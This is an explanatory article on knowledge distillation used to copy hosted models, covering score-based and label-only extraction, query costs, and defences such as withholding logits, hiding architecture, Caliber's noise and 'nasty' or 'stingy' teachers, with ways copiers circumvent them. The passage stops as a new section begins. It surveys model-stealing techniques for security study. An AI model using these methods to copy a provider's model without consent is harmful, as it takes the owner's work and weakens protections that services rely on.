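# Withholding a Model's Outputs and Architecture to Prevent Imitation by Distillation

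## Distillation, and what a provider can withhold

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers took up the method to shrink their own models. A laboratory trains a large, slow model, trains a small student on its outputs, and puts the student on phones or cheap servers. But the two models need not have the same owner. A company that sells access to a model through an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends requests and receives answers, also gives customers outputs they could use to train a copy. Imitation is distillation without the owner's consent, usually by someone who knows neither the teacher's design nor its training data.

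Two of the protections against distillation work by withholding information. Output censorship omits part of what the model computed, such as its scores or reasoning, from the response. Architecture concealment hides the model's size, layer structure, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) or the base model it was built on. The phrase "agnostic teacher architecture", sometimes used in this context, has no settled meaning. In the distillation literature, "model-agnostic" usually describes a copying method that works whatever the teacher's design, so it refers to a property of the attack.

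### From logits to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a modern vocabulary can run to more than a hundred thousand tokens. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, normally 1. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. An image classifier works the same way, except that it scores a fixed list of classes and runs only once.

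Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that their logits are 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 1, and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 2. The higher temperature keeps the order the same but raises the second token's probability from about a seventh of the first's to more than a third. A customer who receives only text sees none of these numbers. At temperature 1, the customer gets the first token about 87 times in 100, and can't tell from seeing it that the second was seven times as likely as the third.

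### What the scores add to a label

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a picture of a BMW to explain why a classifier's lower probabilities are valuable. A good classifier gives the picture a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The ratio between those probabilities indicates which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not. With handwritten digits, one 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. Numbers that small have almost no influence on training at temperature 1. Raising the temperature in both models makes them large enough for the student to learn from.

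The usual training objective adds this matching to ordinary training on correct answers. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the quantity to minimise is

L = α · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q₁)

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's at temperature 1, y is the correct label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero only when student and teacher agree on everything. (Hinton and his co-authors wrote the teacher term as a cross-entropy too. The difference is a constant that does not depend on the student, so training comes out the same.) The factor T² is there because the teacher term's pull on the student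 weakens roughly as 1/T², and without a correction every change of temperature would also shift the balance between the terms.

We can compare two students of the same three-token teacher, with the first token as the correct answer. The first student has exactly the teacher's logits. The second has logits of 4, 0 and 2, so the values for the two incorrect tokens are swapped. Both students assign a probability of 0.867 to the correct token, so the label term is 0.143 for each and doesn't distinguish between them. The teacher term is zero for the first student. For the second, it is 0.155 at temperature 2, or 0.619 after multiplying by T², and training pushes that student's logits towards the teacher's.

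On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20. The 146 was easy to improve on, because that network had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After they corrected one constant in its scoring, which they tuned on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. In training, it had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

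### Training on text alone

The same loss works for a language model, one token at a time, as long as the copier has the teacher's probabilities at every position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, called this word-level distillation and also presented a method that needs only finished sentences. Ideally, a student translator would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations of a sentence. That would require summing over exponentially many translations, so they used a single one, the most probable they could find. They trained a teacher, ran it over the training set with beam search (which extends several promising partial translations at once), and trained the student on the output with ordinary cross-entropy, as if a human translator had written it.

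Their English–German teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. The student scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when it was trained on the original data and picked the likeliest word at each step. Word-level distillation, which uses the teacher's full scores, raised this to 15.4. Sequence-level distillation, which uses only the teacher's text, raised it to 18.9, above the teacher's own 17.7 under the same conditions. The gap between the two methods narrowed when the students used beam search (19.0 for sequence-level against 17.7 for word-level), and it disappeared on a smaller Thai–English task. Kim and Rush suspected that a small model does better to copy the teacher's most likely translation than to spread its capacity over every translation the teacher could produce.

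But they owned their teacher, and beam search uses the teacher's internal probabilities to choose the text. A customer of a commercial API usually gets randomly sampled text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, observes that sampled sequences still give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on them has the same objective as training on the full scores. The estimate is noisier, so the copier needs more samples. *SODA* (2026) calls sequence-level distillation the dominant approach for closed teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude.

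### The ladder of access

The interface determines what an outsider can observe, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services*, a review of the security of hosted models. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks a classifier's possible responses in ascending order: the label alone, the label with its score, the top k scores, all scores, and raw logits. For language models, the ranking has the weights at the top and, near the bottom, the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its final answer and which classifiers lack.

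| What the copier receives | Methods this level adds |
|---|---|
| Weights | Outright duplication, further training, matching of the teacher's internal states |
| All logits | Matching of the full distribution at every token; computing some parameters directly |
| Top-k log-probabilities | Approximate matching of the distribution; recovery of some design details |
| Text with reasoning | Fine-tuning on worked solutions |
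| Final answer only | Fine-tuning on answers; training against a model that tells teacher from student |

Someone who has a model's weights hardly needs distillation, because they already have the model. If they want a smaller version, they can train a student to match the teacher's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that this often requires complicated layer matching specific to the architecture, which matching the logits avoids. Knowledge of the design helps a copier most at this level of access, which a provider already prevents by keeping its weights private.

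Standard methods of distilling from logits, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains, compare next-token probabilities over a shared vocabulary, so the student's and teacher's probabilities don't line up if the two models split text into different tokens. Cross-tokenizer methods work around this problem. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) surveys several and classifies them as needing access to the teacher's internals. Keeping the tokenizer secret therefore somewhat hinders a copier who has logits, but not one who trains on the teacher's text, since any tokenizer can split that text.

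Scores also permit on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token. Ordinary distillation trains the student only on text the teacher wrote, so the student doesn't learn how to continue after its own early mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on a competition mathematics test, using open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) as both teacher and student. Training on 400,000 teacher-written solutions brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 further prompts. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% with teacher-written text alone would have taken about two million solutions in all, and estimated that on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation. If the extrapolation holds, a copier denied scores could still gain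 those last ten points, but would need much more teacher-written text and computation.

An interface that returns some log-probabilities may still not support on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's log-probabilities for tokens the student chose. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for instance, used the 16 tokens the student rated highest at each position. A typical commercial top-k list covers the tokens the teacher rated highest, in text the teacher wrote.

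How useful such a list is for ordinary distillation depends on the task and on the copier's care. Jagielski and his co-authors attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their larger copy, trained on a tenth of a public image set, reached 83.5% top-five accuracy with the public labels, 84.8% with all the classifier's probabilities and 85.0% with only the five highest, so withholding the rest gave no protection. Language has a much longer tail of possible answers. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) found that naive use of fewer than about 25 tokens per position made their students worse than no distillation at all, because training drove the probability of every unlisted token towards zero. Assigning the missing probability to the token that came next in the training text recovered 73% of the full benefit at 20 tokens and 97% at 100.

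OpenAI's API likewise lets customers request at most twenty log-probabilities per token, for models that return them. Many of its newer models return none. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

Once a provider withholds the scores and returns only text, the next thing it can remove is the reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) gives some idea of how much the reasoning helps a student model. The researchers cut an open-weight model to half its size, which lowered its result on a general-knowledge exam from about 84 to 40, and then trained the smaller model to sort financial headlines into 35 types. Students that learned from the teacher's labels alone, through small add-on sets of weights, stayed near 40 on the exam. Students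 that learned from both labels and reasoning traces recovered part of the lost knowledge, even though the traces were about headlines. The two set-ups also differed in how many weights were trained, so the comparison indicates that traces help but doesn't reliably measure how much.

A student model can learn from a teacher's final answers in more ways than simple fine-tuning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. The discriminator keeps training alongside the student. The student thus gets feedback on its own answers, as in on-policy distillation, without the teacher having to grade them.

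### Imitation and exact extraction

All of these methods copy a model's behavior. Recovering its parameters or design is a different task, although the term "model extraction" covers both. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls the two functionality extraction and component extraction. Jagielski and colleagues divide the goals more finely. Accuracy means doing the task well, fidelity means giving the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, and functional equivalence means agreeing with it on every possible input. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot recover the exact weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the incoming weights and bias of a neuron of the common ReLU type and halving its outgoing weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

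Training can give a copier an accurate model, but only limited fidelity, meaning agreement with the original's outputs. When the same researchers trained copies of a small clothing-image classifier on the original's training set, the copies agreed with it on about 93.4% of test images. Fixing every source of randomness they could control raised agreement only to 93.7%.

To get past this limit, they computed the weights directly instead of training. Their target was a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at folds, and each fold is where one unit switches on. The attacker queries inputs along a line to find the folds, then compares the slopes on either side of each fold to get that unit's incoming weights up to their sign. Further queries settle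 the signs, and algebra gives the last layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) took the approach further and matched some networks to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but about one input in a billion.

The attack on the two-layer network assumes raw logits at 64-bit precision, far more than any chat service returns. Attacks of this kind need numerical outputs, but even a few can be enough for a partial result. For example, researchers used log-probabilities to recover the hidden dimension of OpenAI models, which is the length of the internal vector used to compute the logits. Output censorship is therefore a much better defence against parameter extraction than against imitation, which can work from text alone.

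### The head start from open-weight models

Imitation also takes less computation than it used to, for a reason no provider controls. Thinking Machines Lab divides the making of a language model into pre-training, which gives it language and general knowledge, mid-training, which adds specialist knowledge, and post-training, which shapes its behaviour. Pre-training normally takes most of the computation. A copier who downloads an open-weight model can skip that stage and needs the teacher only for the rest. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and concluded that earlier work had overlooked this advantage. Copiers of language models normally have it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe how the field moved from compressing a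 model's architecture to teaching open models such as LLaMA and Mistral particular skills drawn from closed ones. Developers built the early ChatGPT imitations this way.

The experiment by Chi and colleagues shows how large the head start can be. They collected about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, and used them to train downloaded Qwen and Llama models, without using any knowledge of its design. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the results on everyday chat prompts. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0 before training on any of GPT-5-Chat's answers. It scored 50.6 after sequence-level distillation and 52.1 after training with the discriminator.

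Those gaps are small, and the team picked the checkpoint with the best grade for each run, so the copy's apparent lead over its teacher means little. The test also cannot show whether the copy acquired the abilities people pay for, because a free model starts within two points of the teacher on it. On prompts from a different source, sequence-level distillation lowered the same Qwen model's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while the discriminator method raised it to 50.4.

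## Confidence scores from commercial prediction services, 2016

In 2016, many of the models on sale were small enough for a copier to reconstruct by algebra. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the start-up BigML ran prediction services, which trained a model on a table of data that a customer uploaded and then used it to classify new cases the customer sent. Google and BigML also let customers sell their models' predictions to other people, and Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per thousand predictions. All four services returned a confidence score with each predicted class, which was the probability that the model gave to that class. Amazon's scores had 16 significant digits.

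Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an outsider could use the confidence scores from commercial prediction services to rebuild the models. They attacked only models from their own accounts, and they warned the companies in February 2016.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, which every service they reviewed offered, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

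p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Here x is the list of d features, w the list of d weights and β the constant. Turning the formula round gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β, which enter the equation linearly. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries give as many equations as unknowns.

Take a lender's model that predicts default from two features, debt and income, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its secret weights are 1.5 for debt and −2 for income, and its constant is 0.3. The attacker sends three made-up borrowers:

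| Debt | Income | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57444 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85815 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15447 | −1.7 |

The first row gives the constant, 0.3. Subtracting the constant from the second row gives the debt weight, 1.5, and subtracting it from the third gives the income weight, −2. Any three borrowers would work unless they lie on one straight line, which randomly chosen borrowers almost never do.

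Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy a model trained on one of their two-class data sets. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the original's by less than a billionth. The queries would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service, regardless of how much data the owner had paid to collect.

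Models with more classes have more weights, but each answer also contains more scores. To copy these models, the researchers numerically fitted a new model to the returned probabilities, which amounts to distillation. With a regression, the fitting error has a single lowest point, so training leads to the original's function. An average of 260 queries was enough for a perfect match. Training is not guaranteed to recover the function of a small neural network. Copying one with 2,225 unknown parameters to 99.96% agreement on test data took 11,125 queries, though a tenth as many gave 98.2%.

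### Decision trees and undocumented designs

A BigML decision tree has no weights to solve for. It sends each case through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds some threshold, ending at a leaf that holds a label and a score. If no other leaf has the same label and score, the pair identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time, notes when the pair changes, and narrows down the threshold by repeated halving. BigML also answered queries with features missing, which let the attacker map the tree from the top. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a 26-leaf credit-rating tree exactly with 1,150 such queries, compared with 1,722 queries when no features were missing. Queries with missing features also made copies more accurate when many leaves shared the same label and score. For one tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs, the copy agreed with the original on 92%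 of test inputs without such queries and 100% with them.

Amazon documented only some of the steps its service applied to data before the regression, and Google did not disclose its training algorithm. This was an early, partial form of architecture concealment. The researchers guessed Amazon's undocumented steps, ran the extraction on that assumption, and checked whether the copy predicted the service's answers. In this way they worked out how Amazon grouped numbers into bins and which of two common multi-class designs it used. Hiding the design did little to hinder them because so few standard designs were in use. Their most expensive extraction on Amazon took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, cost 15 cents, and produced a copy that matched the original on every test input.

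### Rounding the scores

Tramèr and colleagues then tested two ways of returning less information. One was to round the scores, an idea from earlier work on privacy attacks. If the lender's service had returned rounded scores of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.15, the same algebra would have given weights of 1.53 and −2.02 and a constant of 0.28. For a borrower with a debt of 0.5, the original model changes its prediction at an income of 0.525 and the copy at 0.520. More queries would narrow the gap, because rounding errors on different inputs partly cancel.

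Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack against multi-class regressions, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it remained far more accurate than the best attack using labels alone. Rounding protected classification trees better, because it makes more leaves share a score. Three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on most of these trees, though two trees gained no protection until scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

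### Returning only the label

The other remedy was to drop the scores. The lender's service would then return only "default" or "repay", with the label changing where the probability crosses one half. An attacker can still find where the label changes. With debt at 0, the service returns "default" at income 0 and "repay" at income 1. Ten more queries, each halving the remaining interval, place the change at an income of 0.15, to within a thousandth. With debt at 1, another ten place it at 0.90. Two points determine a straight line, so about 24 labels reveal the same boundary that three scores did.

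Labels alone don't fully reveal a lending model. Doubling every weight and the constant leaves the decision boundary unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme, and an attacker can't distinguish the two models however many labels they collect. The attacker gets a copy that accepts and rejects the same borrowers but can't estimate how risky each one is.

Lowd and Meek published a line-search attack of this kind in 2005. It needed about 2,050 queries on the two-class models, 50 times as many as equation solving. Tramèr and colleagues found a method that needs fewer queries, called adaptive retraining. The attacker trains a rough copy on labels for random inputs, queries the service on the inputs where the copy is least certain, retrains, and repeats. The table gives average query counts and agreement with the original model. The label-only figures come from adaptive retraining, except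 for neural networks, where it did little better than random queries.

| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

Removing the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries an attacker needed by between 20 and 100, because a label carries so little information. As Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation*, a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer. A score with five decimals can carry nearly 17. But a service can't withhold labels and still sell predictions, and each label shows which side of the model's boundary an input falls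 on. An attacker can make up for the missing scores by buying more labels.

Whether the higher price matters depends on what the attacker wants. At Google's minimum rate, the price of copying the average neural network would have risen from about $2.70 to $54. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker trying to save on fees would gain anything at that price over using the service honestly. An attacker who wants to study a spam filter or an intrusion detector in order to evade it has a stronger motive and may find the extra cost trivial.

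Withholding confidence scores also harms honest customers who need them. A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants can work with labels, but one that sets interest rates by risk needs the probability. Tramèr and colleagues recognised this and proposed removing scores only where applications didn't need them. Services could also return only the few highest scores, a compromise used in later defences.

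### The price of exact weights from labels

Imitating a model from its labels alone has since become routine in research. In the largest category of attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, the attacker sees only the target model's labels, uses a different architecture, and queries the target with images unrelated to its task.

Recovering a deep network's weights from labels is much harder. The attack on ReLU networks described earlier relies on changes in the slope of the output, and labels have no slope. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) described an attack designed to work from labels alone. The attacker follows the boundary between two classes until it bends, which happens where a neuron inside the network switches on or off. With enough of these bends, the attacker can work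 out the weights. The work grows only polynomially with the size of the network. However, when the researchers demonstrated the attack on a trained network of 935,370 parameters, they read some quantities from inside the model that an outsider would have to estimate.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted four small image classifiers without inside access. Each classifier had four or six layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the original on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs. Each extraction took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, that would cost roughly $500,000 to $11 million for a network of about 14,000 parameters. The attacker also has to know the number of layers and neurons, so keeping the architecture secret would hinder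 this kind of extraction, though it hardly hinders imitation.

Raw outputs also reduce the number of queries this kind of attack needs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, used about 2.1 billion labels to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic image network. An earlier attack with raw outputs used about 164 million queries. The two methods differ, so the 13-fold difference is only a rough guide to how much raw outputs help.

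### Caliber and services that must return scores

Some services can't drop their confidence scores because customers depend on them. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes degrading the scores instead, and only for accounts that a detector has flagged as possible copiers. These accounts keep working, but with random noise added to the logits behind each answer. This is milder than a ban, which requires the provider to be nearly certain that an account is copying.

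The difficulty is choosing how much noise, since an amount that wrecks one model barely affects another. Caliber measures noise against the typical gap between a model's two highest logits:

v = σ² / S²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the median gap over a set of test inputs. Suppose the top two logits are 4 and 2, a gap of 2. Noise with σ = 1 puts the second above the first about 8% of the time, and noise with σ = 2 does so about 24% of the time. When plotted against v, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for every model tested. The provider fits that curve, chooses what share of its accuracy the model should keep, and uses the curve to find how much noise to add. Across 25 combinations of image model and data set, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.1% on average.

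To test how well a copier would do, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 image classifier on half of a 100-class data set and trained three student models on its scores for the other half. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No noise | Teacher keeps 95% | Teacher keeps 85% | Teacher keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-110) | 64.0 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 47.2 |
| Student, ResNet-56 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
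| Student, ResNet-110 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| Student, VGG-16 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 51.5 |

The student with the teacher's architecture had an advantage of about one point without noise and no advantage over VGG-16 with noise, so hiding the architecture would have added almost no protection. The noise made all three students less accurate, but it reduced the accuracy of the teacher's answers more. At the strongest setting, the answers sent to the flagged account lost 16.8 points of accuracy, while the students lost between 8.6 and 10.8, because training on thousands of noisy answers averages some of the noise away. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would therefore lose more accuracy than a copier would.

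Wang and colleagues repeated the test with language models answering multiple-choice exam questions, where the scores covered only the answer letters. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 72.0%. Distillation from its clean scores raised a 3-billion-parameter student from 64.2% to 67.8%. At the defence's mildest setting, that student reached 67.9%, about the same as with no defence. With the teacher held to 75% of its accuracy, the student ended at 62.9%, below its starting score. A 1.5-billion-parameter student also gained nothing at that setting, but the smallest, with half a billion parameters, improved from 44.1% to 46.4%.

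A copier can also remove the noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the answers. In a separate run on the image task, a student trained on one noisy answer per picture reached 50.0% accuracy. Four answers per picture raised this to 56.9% and sixteen to 60.4%, compared with 60.5% without any defence. The provider can stop averaging from working on exact repeats by tying the noise to the input, so that the same picture always gets the same wrong scores. The student then reached only 50.3% with sixteen queries per picture. However, slightly altered pictures get new noise, so a copier can still average the answers across altered versions of a picture.

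A student trained on clean labels alone also reached 60.5% in this experiment, so dropping the scores would have given no protection. Caliber can make a label-only service harder to copy, but only by returning wrong labels to the flagged customer. Its broadest tests used image classifiers, while the copying campaigns that companies now report mostly target language models. Noise on every token could compound in free-form text, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

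## Models that distort or cut their scores

Caliber adds noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged. An owner can instead alter the scores that every customer receives, while keeping the top answer the same. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to do this, for image classifiers and later for language models. Some train the model to give misleading scores to the wrong classes, and others delete those scores. In both cases, the owner assumes that copiers need the lower scores more than honest customers do.

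### The Nasty Teacher

The earliest of these defences is the Nasty Teacher, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) presented in *Undistillable*. The owner trains an ordinary classifier and freezes it, then trains another one, normally of the same design, to minimise

L = CE(y, n₁) − ω · T² · KL(n ‖ r)

Here n₁ and n are the new model's probabilities at temperature 1 and at temperature T, r is the frozen model's probabilities at temperature T, and y is the correct label. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers. The divergence term has a minus sign, so training pushes the new model's scores away from the frozen model's normal ones, and ω sets how strongly. On a 100-class data set, Ma and colleagues used ω = 0.005 and T = 20, which gave the divergence a weight of 0.005 × 20² = 2.

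The two terms conflict less than they seem to, because a large lead for the right class pushes the other classes' probabilities close to zero at temperature 1. Suppose a ten-class nasty teacher gives a picture of a dog a logit of 12 for dog, 8 for bird, 2 for cat and 0 for everything else. At temperature 1, dog gets 0.982 and bird 0.018, which looks like a confident, correct answer. At temperature 4, dog gets 0.556, bird 0.205 and cat 0.046. A student trained to match the temperature-4 probabilities learns that dogs resemble birds far more than they resemble cats.

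Ma and colleagues tested the defence on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In each pair, the first figure is for a normal teacher and the second for a nasty one.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ShuffleNetV2 student | MobileNetV2 student | ResNet-18 student |
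|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no teacher | – | 71.2 | 69.1 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.4 / 77.4 | 74.2 / 64.5 | 73.1 / 3.5 | 79.0 / 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.1 / 77.1 | 74.0 / 63.2 | 72.8 / 3.4 | 79.7 / 71.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-29 | 81.9 / 80.3 | 74.5 / 59.0 | 72.4 / 1.6 | 80.8 / 68.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, no teacher | – | 55.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 58.7 / 57.8 | 58.1 / 23.2 | 56.0 / 1.8 | 61.5 / 44.7 |
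| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.0 / 60.1 | 58.0 / 41.8 | 54.2 / 1.4 | 62.0 / 48.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt-29 | 62.8 / 60.2 | 57.9 / 42.7 | 54.3 / 1.1 | 62.4 / 54.5 |

The damage was milder on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6%. A small five-layer student reached 82.5% with the nasty teacher, compared with 87.8% with the normal one and 86.6% without a teacher. Ma and colleagues suggested that weaker students lose more accuracy because they depend more on the teacher's guidance.

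Knowing the teacher's design did not help a copier. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-18 was less accurate than the same network trained alone. A student larger than its teacher also did worse, with a ResNet-50 reaching 78.1% when trained alone but only 74.3% when it learned from a nasty ResNet-18.

The copier in these tests had the teacher's entire labelled training set, so it could reach the accuracy in the "no teacher" rows without using the service. A normal teacher raised that accuracy by at most 4.3 points. A copier whose student had 3% accuracy would discover the problem by checking it on a few test pictures, discard it, and lose only the few points a normal teacher would have added.

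Ma and colleagues also tested a copier who has no pictures or labels and trains a second network to generate pictures. On CIFAR-10, this copier's student reached 92.5% accuracy with a normal teacher and 86.2% with a nasty one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.1% and 65.7%. The defence lowered the student's accuracy by five or six points but did not prevent a working copy.

### Keeping only the top scores

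A nasty teacher still ranks the right class first, so it was unclear why its scores do so much harm. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, attributed the harm to sparsity, meaning that a nasty teacher puts nearly all its probability on a few classes. They proposed a simpler defence, the Stingy Teacher, which needs no retraining. The owner leaves the N highest logits of an ordinary model unchanged and sets the rest to minus infinity, so the other classes get a probability of exactly zero.

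Suppose a model with 100 classes keeps only two logits, 4 for the right class and 2 for the runner-up. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 20, they are 0.525 and 0.475, and the other 98 classes still have zero probability. A student that starts with equal probabilities for all 100 classes then has a teacher loss of 3.913. Ruling out the 98 deleted classes accounts for 3.912 of that, and telling the right class from the runner-up accounts for 0.001, or about 0.03%. At temperature 1, the same distinction accounts for nearly 8% of the loss. The student at temperature 20 therefore learns mostly which classes to exclude, and little about which of the remaining two is right.

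Excluding those classes also requires extreme logits. At temperature 20, the 98 deleted classes together still hold 1% of the student's probability when their logits are about 170 below those of the two kept classes. The right class's logit is only 2 above the runner-up's, so a small error in fitting the large gap can reverse the order of these two classes.

The standard distillation loss makes the problem worse. It multiplies the teacher term by T² because that term's pull on the student normally weakens as 1/T². One factor of 1/T comes from the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which narrows as higher temperatures flatten both. For a deleted class, the teacher's probability is zero at every temperature, so at the start of training, raising the temperature barely narrows the gap. At temperature 20, the T² factor therefore makes the pull 20 times too strong. Ma, Chen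 and their co-authors had also given the teacher term 90% of the weight, following common practice. With both factors, the loss multiplies the teacher term by 360 and the correct-label term by 0.1.

Ma, Huang and colleagues reported that the Stingy Teacher harmed students even more than the Nasty Teacher, both with and without training pictures. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, later found little harm when they tried ordinary distillation on eight teacher–student pairs with stingy teachers. The students' accuracy ranged from 0.15 points below to 0.62 points above that of students trained with no teacher. The two teams used different networks and training settings. Jagielski and colleagues had likewise found that cutting an image classifier's response to its five highest probabilities did not harm their copy.

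The defence hardly affects the service's accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 had 77.81% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with or without it. But customers lose every score below the cutoff, which matters if they need to rank many possible answers.

### Lower temperatures and top labels

The copier can avoid much of this harm by changing the temperature, which the provider doesn't control. Even a copier who receives probabilities instead of logits can do this. Ye and colleagues describe the conversion:

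pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Raising 0.88 and 0.12 to the power 1/20 and rescaling them gives 0.525 and 0.475. A copier who leaves the original scores at temperature 1 gets a target that clearly favours the right class. The deleted scores stay at zero at every temperature, but the student no longer confuses the two remaining classes.

Lowering the temperature is less effective against a nasty teacher, whose scores are wrong as well as sparse. Ma and colleagues trained students at temperatures from 1 to 20. The harm generally grew with temperature, but some remained at 1. Students also did better when the teacher term had less weight, though reducing that weight limits what they can gain from any teacher.

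A copier can also ignore the scores and train on the top label, which neither defence changes. The nasty ResNet-18 still labelled 94.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so its labels were almost as useful as a normal model's. In the Caliber experiments, students trained on clean labels were as accurate as students trained on undefended scores. The Nasty and Stingy Teachers therefore protect a model at most as well as returning only labels would.

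### Recovering knowledge from a nasty teacher

Labels alone don't give the copier the few extra points of accuracy that a normal teacher's scores can add. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attacks meant to recover those points from a nasty teacher's scores.

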